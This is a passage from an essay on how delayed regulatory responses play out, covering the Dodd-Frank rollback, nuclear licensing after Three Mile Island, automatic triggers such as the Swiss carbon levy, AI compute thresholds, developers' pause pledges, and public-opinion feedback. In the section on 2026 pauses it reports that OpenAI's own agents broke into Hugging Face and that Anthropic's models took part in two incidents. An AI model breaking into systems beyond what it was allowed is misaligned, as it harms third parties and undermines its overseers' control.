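Other parts of the Act weakened before anyone could judge their effects. Regulators proposed limits on bankers' bonuses in 2011 and again in 2016, but had adopted neither proposal when Coffee wrote. The Volcker Rule, which stops banks from speculating with their own funds, took effect in July 2015, and regulators proposed relaxing it less than three years later. Lobbying explains this retreat better than any discovery that the rules had gone too far. Party politics explains only some of it, because the retreat began under Obama and the 2018 law had support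 from both parties.

Romano, in *Dodd-Frank's Regulatory Morass*, blames the law's political origins for its costly implementation, but a costly law is not necessarily too strong. Congress passed it mainly to prevent another panic, rather than to stop the one that had ended by 2010. The end of that panic therefore doesn't show that the law was an overcorrection, because the banks could still have been fragile.

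A post from the University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2020) expresses doubt that the reforms made finance safer. It cites one global measure of systemic risk that was higher than in 2008, and a finding by Natasha Sarin and Larry Summers that the reforms had no material effect on key measures of how much risk banks take. Because the first measure is global, it is weak evidence about American law.

In March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank failed with about $209 billion in assets, between the old and new thresholds. In its own review, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers first, but also found that looser rules and gentler supervision after 2018 had made effective oversight harder. The rollback seems to have gone too far, at least for this bank.

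### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped issuing operating licences for almost a year, then demanded changes to control rooms, training and emergency plans. American utilities ordered no new reactors for about three decades.

The collapse in reactor orders was nearly complete by 1978, so it cannot have been a panicked response to the 1979 accident. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and only two in 1978, and they later cancelled every reactor ordered after 1974. Demand for electricity had been growing by about 7 per cent a year, enough to double in a decade, but growth slowed sharply after the 1973 oil crisis. Interest rates and construction costs also rose.

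Regulation may still have contributed to the collapse, because safety and environmental rules had been tightening since the early 1970s and making plants more expensive. The accident itself did the most harm to reactors already under construction, whose owners had to change designs partway through and pay high interest on unfinished plants.

The new emergency-planning rules also gave opponents a way to block a finished plant. On Long Island, Suffolk County decided in 1983 that it could not evacuate people safely and refused to take part in planning for the Shoreham reactor. The owner completed the plant at a cost of about $6 billion and closed it without selling any of its power commercially.

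The reforms also had benefits. Utilities set up their own institute to inspect one another's plants, and reactors became more reliable. Reactor output rose from less than 60 per cent of its potential in the late 1970s to about 90 per cent by the early 2000s. Better management and longer experience explain part of this increase, so it doesn't show that every new rule was worth its cost.

In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act to make nuclear licensing faster and cheaper, and in May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months. These changes came about 45 years after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, when rising demand for electricity and worries about the climate had made reactors attractive again. They look like a response to those new conditions rather than a delayed correction of the stricter regulation that followed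 the accident.

### Reversals in AI policy

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, 11 months after the release of ChatGPT. Among other things, it required developers to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and to share the results of their safety tests. No publicly known model had used that much computation. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term.

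This reversal clearly came from a change of goals. The Republican platform had promised it the previous July, and nobody had shown that the reporting duty was causing harm. Three days after the revocation, Trump signed an order that made American dominance in AI the aim of policy. Earlier or better information about AI would probably not have changed the outcome.

Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, object that a fixed computing threshold meant for a few exceptional models will eventually cover many ordinary ones. A law with such a threshold becomes broader every year without any new decision, so it may turn into an overcorrection even if it was well judged at the start.

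In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. In 2026 Illinois adopted a new law, while Colorado replaced its own with a weaker one. Colorado's reversal followed complaints about the original law's cost and wasn't partisan, since Democrats controlled the state throughout.

The European Union's decision to postpone its duties for high-risk AI systems is more surprising under Coffee's theory. In 2018 he thought that European financial reforms had lasted because no single party controls the EU, which makes its laws slow to pass and to undo. Yet the EU postponed these duties within about eight months of the Commission proposing the delay. Ursula von der Leyen was president of the Commission when it proposed both the AI Act and the delay, although the European Parliament had moved to the right in between. The official reasons were that standards and national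 authorities were not ready in time, but European leaders had also become more worried about falling behind the United States and China.

Neither the EU's high-risk duties nor Colorado's law had begun to apply, so neither government could have learned from experience that its rules were too strict. None of these reversals therefore resembles that of the taxi board, which changes direction because it learns late of an excess. The delay mattered mainly because it left time for opponents, elections and economic worries to lead to changes in a law before it could do any good or harm.

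### The value of waiting

Some legal scholars conclude that legislators should mostly leave AI alone for now. Dickinson, in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that people first marvel at a new technology, then fear it, and then pass laws against it. The Catholic Church, for example, welcomed the printing press as a "divine art" before coming to fear it. Dickinson thinks such laws protect established companies and soon become outdated, because legislators cannot know how a technology will develop. He prefers to let courts apply general rules on fraud, negligence and contracts.

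His examples include novels, comic books and video games, which were much less dangerous than people feared. Leaded petrol and the gases that damaged the ozone layer would support the opposite conclusion. Courts also offer little to people who suffer losses when no one has broken an existing rule, like the translator in an earlier section.

In *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025) makes the case for waiting with an idea from finance. A company that can postpone an investment holds a *real option*, which is the right but not the obligation to invest later. The option is valuable because the company may learn something in the meantime. A regulator that waits keeps the same kind of option, and loses it by passing a law that is hard to undo.

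A simple calculation shows when this argument works. Suppose a rule costs society *R*, and *q* is the chance that the technology is harmful. If legislators wait until they know, they pay for the rule only if it is needed, but they also suffer the harm *H* that occurs in the meantime. Acting now costs *R*, and waiting costs *q*·(*R* + *H*) on average. Waiting is cheaper if

*H* < *R*·(1 − *q*)/*q*

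Suppose the rule costs 60 and there is a one-half chance that the technology is harmful. Waiting is then worthwhile as long as *H* is below 60. If the technology is harmful, it does 10 units of harm in the first year. The rule stops all further harm immediately.

| Legislators learn the truth after | Cost of acting now | Cost of waiting if harm stays at 10 a year | Cost of waiting if harm doubles every year |
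|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 60 | 35 | 35 |
| 2 years | 60 | 40 | 45 |
| 3 years | 60 | 45 | 65 |
| 4 years | 60 | 50 | 105 |

With steady harm, waiting is better for up to six years. With harm that doubles every year, it is already worse by the third.

Waiting is also much less attractive if the rule may come too late to work. Suppose a harmful technology would do 300 units of harm in total if nobody stopped it. Acting now is better than waiting a year if there is more than about a 22 per cent chance that a rule adopted after one year would no longer stop it. Rinehart argues that for existential risks, detection is more important than prevention. But detection helps only if it comes before the latest start and leaves enough time to respond.

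The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher used the same reasoning in 1974 to argue for caution about development. A government that leaves a valley alone can still build a dam there later, but it cannot restore the valley after flooding it. The value of keeping options open supports whichever choice is easier to undo, which may be regulation or restraint.

Dickinson and Frazier think laws are the harder of the two to undo. They call statutes "sticky" because companies invest in complying with them, and some then benefit from keeping them. For example, a Californian flammability rule for furniture became in effect a national standard and put possibly toxic flame retardants into homes across the country. Laws can last too long, but AI rules have so far been easier to reverse than Dickinson and Frazier assume. Biden's order lasted less than 15 months, and Colorado's law never took effect.

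If legislators can recover half the cost of an unnecessary rule by repealing it, the average cost of acting now falls from 60 to 45. Waiting two years is then no better than acting at once if harm doubles every year. Dickinson and Frazier suggest making repeal easier with a *sunset clause*, under which a law expires unless legislators renew it, but they doubt that American politicians would have the patience to use such clauses well. A sunset clause can also let a law that still works lapse once the public has lost interest, as Downs would expect.

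## Acting ahead of the harm through forecasts and automatic triggers

Legislators who are unsure whether to act now or wait can also do some of each. They can pass a law now that takes effect only if the harm reaches a specified level, act on early signs of trouble, or slow the change to gain time to decide.

*Feedforward* means acting on a measured cause before the harm appears. Some heating systems have a sensor on the outside wall and turn up the boiler when the weather gets colder, while the rooms are still warm. In the tannery example, officials who know what tanning does to a river could demand filters before the first tannery opens. Feedforward removes most of the recognition lag because nobody has to wait for the river to stink.

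An *automatic trigger* is a rule, agreed in advance, that starts a response when an indicator crosses a threshold. The legislature could decide today that tanneries must filter their waste as soon as oxygen in the river falls below a set level. This removes the decision lag, and much of the implementation lag if the tanneries prepare in the meantime. A law that required filters once the tanneries had bought a certain amount of chemicals would combine a trigger with feedforward.

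Slowing the process limits the harm done during the lag but does not shorten it. If the town licenses only one new tannery a year, officials take just as long to respond, but less pollution builds up in the river before they do.

Feedforward on its own doesn't check results. If officials require filters for 100 tonnes of waste a year and the tanneries release 120, the other 20 tonnes keep reaching the river. Engineers therefore usually combine feedforward with feedback, which corrects whatever the forecast missed.

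### Forecasting around a delay

In 1957 the American engineer Otto Smith designed a controller, now called the *Smith predictor*, for processes with a long dead time. It contains a model of the process and works in three steps:

1. It calculates what its own recent actions should have achieved by now, although the measurements don't show it yet.
2. It acts on this calculated present state instead of the old reading.
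3. When a measurement arrives, it compares the figure with what the model had predicted for that moment and corrects for the difference.

If the model is exact, the difference between its prediction and the measured result is always zero, and the delay no longer causes swings. A beer game player who subtracts every case already on order from the next order corrects for the delay in much the same way.

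The taxi board could use this method even with a count that is four years old, by subtracting the licences it has withdrawn since. With *k* = 0.5, the surplus of 100 taxis would then fall to 61 after one year, 37 after two and 14 after four, as if there were no delay. Without the subtraction, the board would end up 150 taxis short and the swings would keep growing.

The method doesn't help with surprises. If 100 taxis move in from a neighbouring city, the board still learns of it four years later. The method also depends on the board knowing roughly what effect its measures have, but the swings start to grow only if each withdrawal has more than about two and a half times the effect the board assumes.

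Forecast errors matter much more when a process grows by itself. Smith's original design fails for such a process because any small error in the model grows along with it. Later designs restart the forecast from each new reading, but errors still grow by the factor *e*^(*p*τ), as they did for the central bank. British advisers in March 2020 had a forecast, but it badly underestimated how fast infections were doubling.

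Another weakness of forecasts about people is that people may react to them. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, give the example of algorithms that predict house prices. Buyers and sellers use the predictions, so the predictions affect prices, which then feed into later predictions.

### Taxes and benefits that respond by themselves

The most widespread automatic responses are in tax and benefit systems. When people lose income, they pay less tax and some start to receive benefits, so their spending falls by less than their earnings. Economists call these rules *automatic stabilisers*. They need no threshold or announcement, and their effect is proportional to the loss of income and fades as incomes recover.

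Mathias Dolls, Clemens Fuest and Andreas Peichl (2012) simulated how much of a shock these rules absorb. When all incomes fall by the same percentage, taxes and benefits offset 38 per cent of the loss in the European Union and 32 per cent in the United States. When the loss comes from unemployment, they offset 47 per cent in the European Union and 34 per cent in the United States. These figures describe household income, and the effect on the whole economy may be smaller. Alisdair McKay and Ricardo Reis (2016) estimated that American stabilisers had steadied consumption but done little to reduce swings in output, and that they mattered more when interest rates could not go any lower.

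American unemployment insurance also has an automatic trigger. Most states pay benefits for up to 26 weeks, and since 1970 a federal law has added at least 13 more when unemployment in a state is high. Under the basic test, the share of insured workers drawing regular benefits must average at least 5 per cent over 13 weeks and be at least a fifth higher than in the same weeks of the previous two years.

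Both halves of this test have caused trouble. The first half leaves out people who have used up their regular benefits or never qualified for them, so it can look low even in a bad slump. The second half switches the extra benefits off when unemployment stays high for more than two years, because unemployment is then no higher than before. In December 2010 Congress therefore let states compare with the previous three years instead. Congress also passed separate emergency extensions for each of the four recessions between 1990 and 2020. The extension for the 2001 recession came in March 2002, about four months after the recession ended, which is the kind of delay the trigger was meant to prevent.

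In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed an indicator that would trigger automatic payments to households. The *Sahm rule* signals a recession when the three-month average of the unemployment rate rises at least half a percentage point above its lowest level of the past year. Applied to past data, it picks up every American recession since 1970 within a few months of its start. By contrast, the committee that officially dates recessions took until December 2008 to announce that one had begun in December 2007.

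Congress never adopted the payments. In the summer of 2024, unemployment crossed Sahm's threshold and no recession followed. Sahm doubted the signal at the time, because part of the rise in unemployment came from more people looking for work. Her plan called for payments worth 0.7 per cent of national output, so this false alarm would have cost roughly $200 billion. A higher threshold would have avoided the false alarm but delayed the payments in a real recession.

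### Stock-market circuit breakers

A *circuit breaker* stops trading when share prices fall by a set amount in a day. American exchanges introduced theirs in 1988, after the October 1987 crash, to give investors time to find out what was happening and decide calmly.

The thresholds for halting trading were first set in points on the Dow Jones index. By October 1997 share prices had risen so far that the first threshold, 350 points, amounted to a fall of only about 4.5 per cent. Trading stopped for half an hour, and after it resumed, prices fell to the second threshold within about 25 minutes. Regulators replaced the points with percentages the next year. An indicator that suits its purpose when legislators choose it can thus become unsuitable simply because of later growth.

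China's circuit breaker lasted four trading days. From 4 January 2016, a fall of 5 per cent in the main index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 7 per cent closed the market until the next day. The market closed early on the first day. On 7 January it closed within half an hour of opening, and that evening the regulator suspended the scheme.

The two thresholds were probably too close together. After the first halt, a further fall of two points was enough to stop trading for the day, so anyone who might need to sell had a reason to do it at once. The rule was meant to calm the market but created reinforcing feedback. It did not cause the whole decline, however, because shares kept falling later that month without it.

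American exchanges now halt trading when the market falls by 7, 13 or 20 per cent. In March 2020 trading halted at the first threshold on four days, and prices never fell to the second. That is consistent with the wider spacing between thresholds working better, but nobody knows how prices would have moved without the halts.

### The Swiss carbon levy

Switzerland has used a trigger in climate policy since 2008. It charges a levy on heating fuels such as oil and gas, and the government sets emission targets in advance for particular years. If emissions exceed the target, the levy rises without a new vote in parliament. The levy started at 12 Swiss francs per tonne of carbon dioxide and rose to 36 in 2010, 60 in 2014, 84 in 2016, 96 in 2018 and 120 in 2022.

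The last rise came because emissions from heating fuels in 2020 were 31 per cent below their 1990 level, short of the 33 per cent target. The response took about a year from the end of 2020, most of it spent collecting the figures and giving notice. By contrast, ten years passed between agreement on the Kyoto Protocol and the start of its binding targets.

The record is still mixed. The trigger reliably raised the levy all five times that emissions were too high, but each increase was too small to bring emissions down to the next target. Emissions did fall substantially, helped by subsidies for better buildings. By 2022 the levy had also reached the legal maximum, so the trigger could no longer raise it.

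### What happens when a trigger starts to hurt

A legislature can remove a trigger it has set, and is most tempted to do so when the required action is painful. In 1997 Congress adopted a formula to cut doctors' fees under Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, if spending on those fees grew too fast. The formula cut fees once, in 2002. Congress then passed 17 laws to postpone further cuts. By 2015 the postponed cuts added up to more than 20 per cent, which made Congress even less likely to let them happen, and it repealed the formula that year.

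France scheduled yearly increases in its carbon tax but suspended them in December 2018 after weeks of "yellow vest" protests. The Swiss levy has lasted longer. Its increases were modest, and about two-thirds of the money goes back to households and firms, which would lose those payments if the levy ended.

Consent is still a problem in Switzerland, because an automatic trigger saves time by skipping the debate at the moment when people feel the cost. In June 2021, 51.6 per cent of voters rejected a new climate law that would have raised the maximum levy to 210 francs. Six months later, the levy rose to 120 francs anyway under the old law. This was legal, since parliament had approved the old rule, but voters who had just rejected a higher levy might not have found that a convincing justification.

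People can also manage the indicator instead of the problem. French firms with 50 or more employees face many extra duties, and far more firms have 49 employees than 50. If the government moved the threshold, firms would gather just below the new one.

### Thresholds in AI law

The EU's AI Act contains a feedforward trigger. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will. The provider must then test the model for serious risks, reduce them, report incidents and protect the model against theft. A company knows how much computation it plans to use before the model exists, so these duties can begin before anyone is harmed.

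Computation is only a rough guide to danger. Kolt and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation used in training grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. At that rate it grows tenfold in about a year and a half, so a fixed threshold soon covers ordinary models too. Dickinson and Frazier raised this objection to Biden's order. The 350-point threshold on the Dow became outdated in the same way. A threshold can also miss dangerous models. Kolt and colleagues point out that newer models gain abilities by computing for longer when they answer a question, and a threshold for training doesn't count that computation. Developers have also learned to train equally capable models with less computation.

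The Act allows for some of this by letting the Commission change the threshold or add a model that falls below it, and by letting a provider argue that a model above it is not dangerous. These provisions make the trigger more accurate but less automatic, because each one again requires someone to make a decision.

In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Skladany, a law professor at Penn State, wants legislators to go much further and pass laws that branch like a decision tree. Mounting job losses would trigger measures such as extra unemployment benefits, higher taxes on the rich or a universal wage. If employment grows, the law would trigger other measures, such as better sick leave and fewer subsidies for companies. Some measures would work on a sliding scale, such as taxes on the wealthy that rise as incomes become more unequal.

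Using job losses as the indicator has the advantage that nobody has to prove AI caused them, so the translator who had no one to sue would still receive the benefit. The sliding scales are also safer than a single threshold, because a small error in the figures changes the response only slightly.

The proposal is much vaguer about AI models themselves. Skladany suggests, for example, that a law could ban training data about human behavioural weaknesses once models reach a "predetermined AI benchmark", but he doesn't say which benchmark or what score. Choosing these is the main difficulty, as the record of unemployment benefits suggests. He also promises companies the stability of knowing the future rules, which is hard to reconcile with his promise that legislators can change those rules at any time.

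Kolt and colleagues share the worry about late action, but they conclude that regulators should act on partial evidence. If the first results of a safety test suggest that a model has dangerous abilities, for instance, regulators could tighten the rules before the final results arrive. They argue that when harm can spread quickly, the case for strong intervention may weaken over time, because the measure no longer works by the time the evidence is complete. The harm from delay can also multiply, whereas the burden of extra safeguards tends to grow steadily.

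But they doubt that legislators can list every contingency in advance, and they lean towards open-ended standards that leave regulators to judge. Such standards avoid most badly chosen indicators and are harder to game, but they also bring back the decision lag and allow a regulator under pressure to do nothing. Fixed triggers work best where one indicator follows the harm closely, as unemployment follows lost income, but judgement is hard to replace for harms that nobody can yet describe.

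### Developers' promises to pause

AI companies have written their own triggers. In 2023 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a Responsible Scaling Policy that defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require. The company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

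Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that it replaced the old "binary trigger" with more flexible responses, and that one executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic revised the policy three more times by 26 May. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought the company had broken its word, and that some now consider such commitments worthless.

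Skladany had already judged these "if-then commitments" insufficient because they don't bind every developer, carry no penalties and leave a private company to decide what is safe enough. The change in February supports all three criticisms. Companies may still pause, however, as both Anthropic and OpenAI did later that year.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks under its Preparedness Framework. The tests were a few days old, and OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before. It promised to slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards, which the framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). This is close to how a trigger should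 work, because the rule dated from 2023, the threshold counted as reached unless OpenAI could rule it out, and the decision took days.

The other pauses owed less to any earlier rule.

| Pause in 2026 | What prompted it | Prior rule or fresh judgement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI slows work on Astra, August | Tests could not exclude Critical cyber capability | Prior rule |
| OpenAI stops some training for two weeks, August | An attack by its own agents, and the Astra result | Mostly fresh judgement |
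| Anthropic stops some training for several weeks, summer | Two incidents in which its models took part | Fresh judgement |
| Anthropic delays training its next model by at least six weeks, November | No incident; a wish for a higher standard | Fresh judgement |

OpenAI's two-week pause affected *reinforcement learning*, in which a model improves by trial and error. OpenAI said it wanted time to test and strengthen its research environments. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August and restarted it after putting new safety requirements in place, so the company wrote the conditions for restarting during the pause. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied it was simply reacting to the attack, in which its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan (2026) reported in September that Anthropic's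 pause followed two incidents from late July.

Executives decided quickly in these cases without a prior rule, because a few people can decide in days what takes a parliament years. A rule would have helped mainly by letting outsiders know when to expect a pause and hold the company to it, rather than by speeding up the decision. Without one, the executives who chose to pause in November were just as free not to.

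### Slowing AI down

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive proposed slowing the whole AI industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development, a process called *recursive self-improvement*, and that the attack on Hugging Face showed what a more capable group of agents might do. He suggested three steps: outside evaluators with the same access as employees, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and, as far as possible, agreement with authoritarian governments. He linked his goal to an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier".

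A 2023 open letter asked for a six-month pause. Amodei thinks this made little sense then, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to study current models. His claim concerns *k* as well as *p*, since the extra time is supposed to make the response stronger.

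On 30 November, Anthropic announced a much shorter delay of its own, postponing the first stage of training its next model from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* distinguishes this delay from a second measure, a pause in the general release of new advanced models. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, the company was also moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security work.

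A single six-week delay gives everyone only six extra weeks. In the lake example, if the weed starts growing six weeks later, the latest time to start responding is also six weeks later, while halving the weed's growth rate moves that time from four years to ten. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that smaller-scale research will continue during the delay, so the company may later make up part of the lost time.

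A waiting period for every new model, by contrast, lowers the growth rate itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for such "speed limits" and proposes that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

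The table shows how much slower progress would be if each generation of models brought the same proportional improvement and the wait added its full length to the time between generations.

| Time between generations without a wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 10% slower | 33% slower | 43% slower |
| 30 days | 32% slower | 67% slower | 75% slower |

The wait matters more as development speeds up. Even if AI could build its successor in a day, a 60-day wait would allow only about six generations a year. In practice the effect would be smaller, because developers would use the waiting time for other work or argue that a new model was not "much more powerful".

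Amodei also wants the law to stop companies from training or releasing models that reach certain capabilities without matching safeguards. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei prefers this to limits on computing power because it rewards companies for making their models safer. Such a law would make the pledge that Anthropic dropped in February binding on all companies, which answers Anthropic's objection about competitors.

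Competition is the hardest problem for any slowdown. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports Amodei's view that the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another, and that their lead over China seldom exceeds six to 12 months. A six-week delay would use up between a ninth and a quarter of the lead over China. The extra year or two he hopes for would use up all of it, unless Chinese developers also slowed down or export controls on chips held them back.

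Neither government seemed eager for the September proposal. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected it with the words "whoever wins AI wins", while Chinese critics saw it as a way to hold China back.

Investors, at least, did not react badly to the announcement, and Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher that day. One day's trading is weak evidence, though, and Nolan mentions rumours at the time that the company had made a breakthrough against encryption, which could also explain the rise.

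Delay would also do harm if AI does as much good as Amodei expects. He thinks it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would mean six million more deaths. The delay would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe that killed all eight billion people by more than about 0.075 percentage points. The required reduction is much larger for smaller disasters. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether such a catastrophe is a real possibility, and whether slowing down would make it less likely or only let less careful developers take the lead.

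Others object to who is proposing the slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the race is dangerous but questions whether the industry should police itself, and notes that Amodei's company was winning. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) had pointed out in June that an earlier call for a slowdown came days after Anthropic reportedly filed to go public. A company in the lead may well gain from rules that slow everyone, which is a good reason for legislators to set the pace themselves but doesn't show that the present pace is safe.

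Some critics think a slowdown is not enough. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Amodei considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable.

Elon Musk, who runs a competing AI company, supported the September proposal but expected research to continue at the same speed. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that companies could instead hold back new capabilities from the public. Holding them back would do little to prevent developers from losing control of a model in their own laboratories. It could do more for workers, voters and legislators, because how quickly AI replaces people depends on how quickly employers and governments adopt it. A waiting period inside the laboratories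 would not stop employers from replacing staff with the models they already have.

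## Whether society behaves like one control loop

The taxi board, the central bank and the lake dredger all act alone. In a real society, parliaments, courts, companies and households respond to the same problem at different speeds, and they often want different things. The equations for delayed correction leave this out by making four assumptions:

- *One agreed set point.* Everyone wants the same result, such as 1,000 taxis.
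- *One measured variable.* A single figure shows how far off that result is.
- *One controller.* A single authority makes all the corrections.
- *A fixed response rule.* The same reading always leads to the same response.

No large society fully meets any of these conditions. But political scientists have measured at least one feedback loop in democracies over several decades, the one between government spending and public opinion.

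### The public as a thermostat

Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, describes this loop with a short equation. If *S* is what the government spends on something such as defence, and *W* is what the public wants it to spend, then the public's wish for more spending is

*R* = *W* − *S*

If voters notice what the government does, *R* should fall when spending rises. Few people could name a figure for *W*, so pollsters have instead asked Americans almost every year since 1973 whether the government spends too little, too much or about the right amount. Wlezien measured *R* as the percentage who answered "too little" minus the percentage who answered "too much".

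Between 1977 and 1991, each extra 1 per cent that Congress approved for defence lowered *R* by 2.7 points, after allowing for how Americans felt about the Soviet Union. At that rate, a 10 per cent increase would turn a 20-point lead for more spending into a 7-point lead for less. Voters responded to the budget that Congress approved rather than to the later spending, and polls taken in December, soon after the decision, already showed most of the effect.

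The reaction was much weaker elsewhere. Across cities, education, the environment, health and welfare, a 1 per cent rise in total social spending lowered *R* by 0.18 points. Wlezien found no reliable reaction for crime, foreign aid or space exploration.

Soroka and Wlezien (2004), in *Degrees of Democracy*, repeated the test in three countries:

| Country | Clear reaction to spending on | Weak or no reaction to spending on |
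|---|---|---|
| United States | defence, welfare, health, education, environment, cities | none of the six |
| United Kingdom | defence, health, education | roads |
| Canada | welfare, environment | defence, health, education, transport |

Canadians' views on health and education followed total social spending, so people seem to have noticed its general direction but not the details.

Voters can react in this way without reading budgets. According to the Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022), Soroka and Wlezien found that television and newspapers give a good signal of where policy is heading, and that the public as a whole responds, not only its best-informed members. But Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues, in *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, limit this pattern to issues that divide the parties, and find that opinion on cultural change follows long-term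 trends. American support for same-sex marriage, for instance, kept rising for years after it became legal nationwide.

The other half of the loop, from opinion back to policy, is weaker. Wlezien and Soroka's *Political Institutions and the Opinion–Policy Link* (2012), which covers 17 countries, links 10 points more support for spending to spending growth about 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points faster the next year. Even this may overstate voters' influence, because governments and the public could both be reacting to the same events. Wlezien also points out that American opinion grew more conservative through the 1970s and more liberal through the 1980s. If politicians had followed opinion closely, it would have settled quickly.

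This loop steers policy towards what voters want, which is different from steering a harm towards a safe level. If voters underestimate a danger, a perfectly responsive government will do too little about it.

### Where the four assumptions fail

Even for American defence, the set point (the amount of spending people wanted) moved. When dislike of the Soviet Union rose by 10 points, support for more defence spending rose by about 7 points that year and another 6 the next. The amount people wanted spent on defence also grew by roughly 4 per cent a year, and the amount they wanted spent on social programmes grew by 8 per cent. Slow movement is only a small problem for the theory, since a controller can follow a moving target. Disagreement is a bigger problem, because an average of public opinion hides the people who want the opposite of what the majority wants, and they may win the next election.

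Budgets are unusually easy to measure. A voter can look up whether defence spending rose, but no comparable figure exists for things like the fairness of hiring or the quality of public debate.

The response rule isn't fixed either. When unemployment and inflation rose, the British wanted more spending on education, while Canadians wanted less on the environment. Governments' responses vary too. *Intra-government democracy and policy responsiveness to public opinion* (Bohmelt and Ezrow, 2026) cites research linking a government's responsiveness to its institutions and to existing levels of taxes, interest rates and social spending. A value of *k* estimated in one decade may therefore be wrong in the next.

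The assumption of a single controller is the furthest from the truth, and dropping it changes the results most.

### Many centres of decision

In 1961 Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren described American metropolitan areas as *polycentric*, because many overlapping authorities ran them partly independently. Reformers at the time wanted to merge these authorities. Elinor Ostrom's team tested whether merging would help by comparing large city police forces with small ones that served similar neighbourhoods, and found no case in which the large force did better overall.

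She had earlier studied a groundwater basin near Los Angeles, where so many users were pumping that seawater was leaking in. Users went to court in 1945, agreed to limit pumping in 1955, and later helped create a public district to refill the basin. They rescued the basin without a single authority in charge, but the decade they took to agree on the first limits shows that having many centres of decision does not by itself make a response quick.

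Some centres react much faster than a legislature. Courts can act on a single complaint, prices can change within a day, and a newspaper can expose a harm before any official has heard of it. By 1918, American and Canadian life insurers generally refused to cover asbestos workers, more than 50 years before the first general federal limit on asbestos in American workplaces. In September 2023, ten months after ChatGPT's release, Hollywood writers ended a five-month strike with a contract that stops studios from making them use AI. The EU's duties for stand-alone high-risk AI systems will start about five years after ChatGPT's release.

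Each of these loops protects only some of the people affected. The insurers protected themselves, while the workers went on breathing the dust. The writers' contract covers film and television writers, but not translators whose clients have switched to AI.

### What a second, faster loop adds

A quick response can be very valuable even if it cannot solve the problem alone. Suppose accidents with a new kind of scooter double every year, so that *p* is 0.693, and parliament responds only after τ years. With proportional correction, it cannot succeed if τ is more than 1/*p*, or 1.4 years. Now suppose insurers also raise their premiums as soon as claims rise, which puts some riders off. If the strength of this prompt response is *k*₁, the number of accidents follows

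*x*′(*t*) = *p*·*x*(*t*) − *k*₁·*x*(*t*) − *k*·*x*(*t*−τ)

The first two terms combine into (*p* − *k*₁)·*x*(*t*). This is the equation for a single slow response again, but with a lower growth rate, so the longest delay parliament can afford rises from 1/*p* to

1/(*p* − *k*₁)

| Share of growth that insurers cancel | Accidents would then double every | Longest delay for parliament |
|---|---|---|
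| none | year | 1.4 years |
| half | 2 years | 2.9 years |
| three quarters | 4 years | 5.8 years |
| nine tenths | 10 years | 14.4 years |
| all | never | no limit |

If insurers cancel three quarters of the growth, the tolerable delay quadruples, from 1.4 to 5.8 times the original doubling time. Parliament also has more room for error in its response strength *k*, which, with a delay of one year, can be between 0.17 and 1.46 instead of between 0.69 and 1.16.

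By the same arithmetic, the arrangement is fragile. If the insurers' share of the correction falls from nine tenths to three quarters, the longest tolerable delay in parliament's response shortens by more than eight years. A country may come to think its slow procedures are adequate when quicker responses are making most of the correction.

The formula also assumes that the quick response keeps up as accidents multiply. Premiums can do this, because insurers adjust them to the number of claims. But a court that can hear only 200 cases a year has less effect on growth as accidents increase.

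### People who stayed at home before the order came

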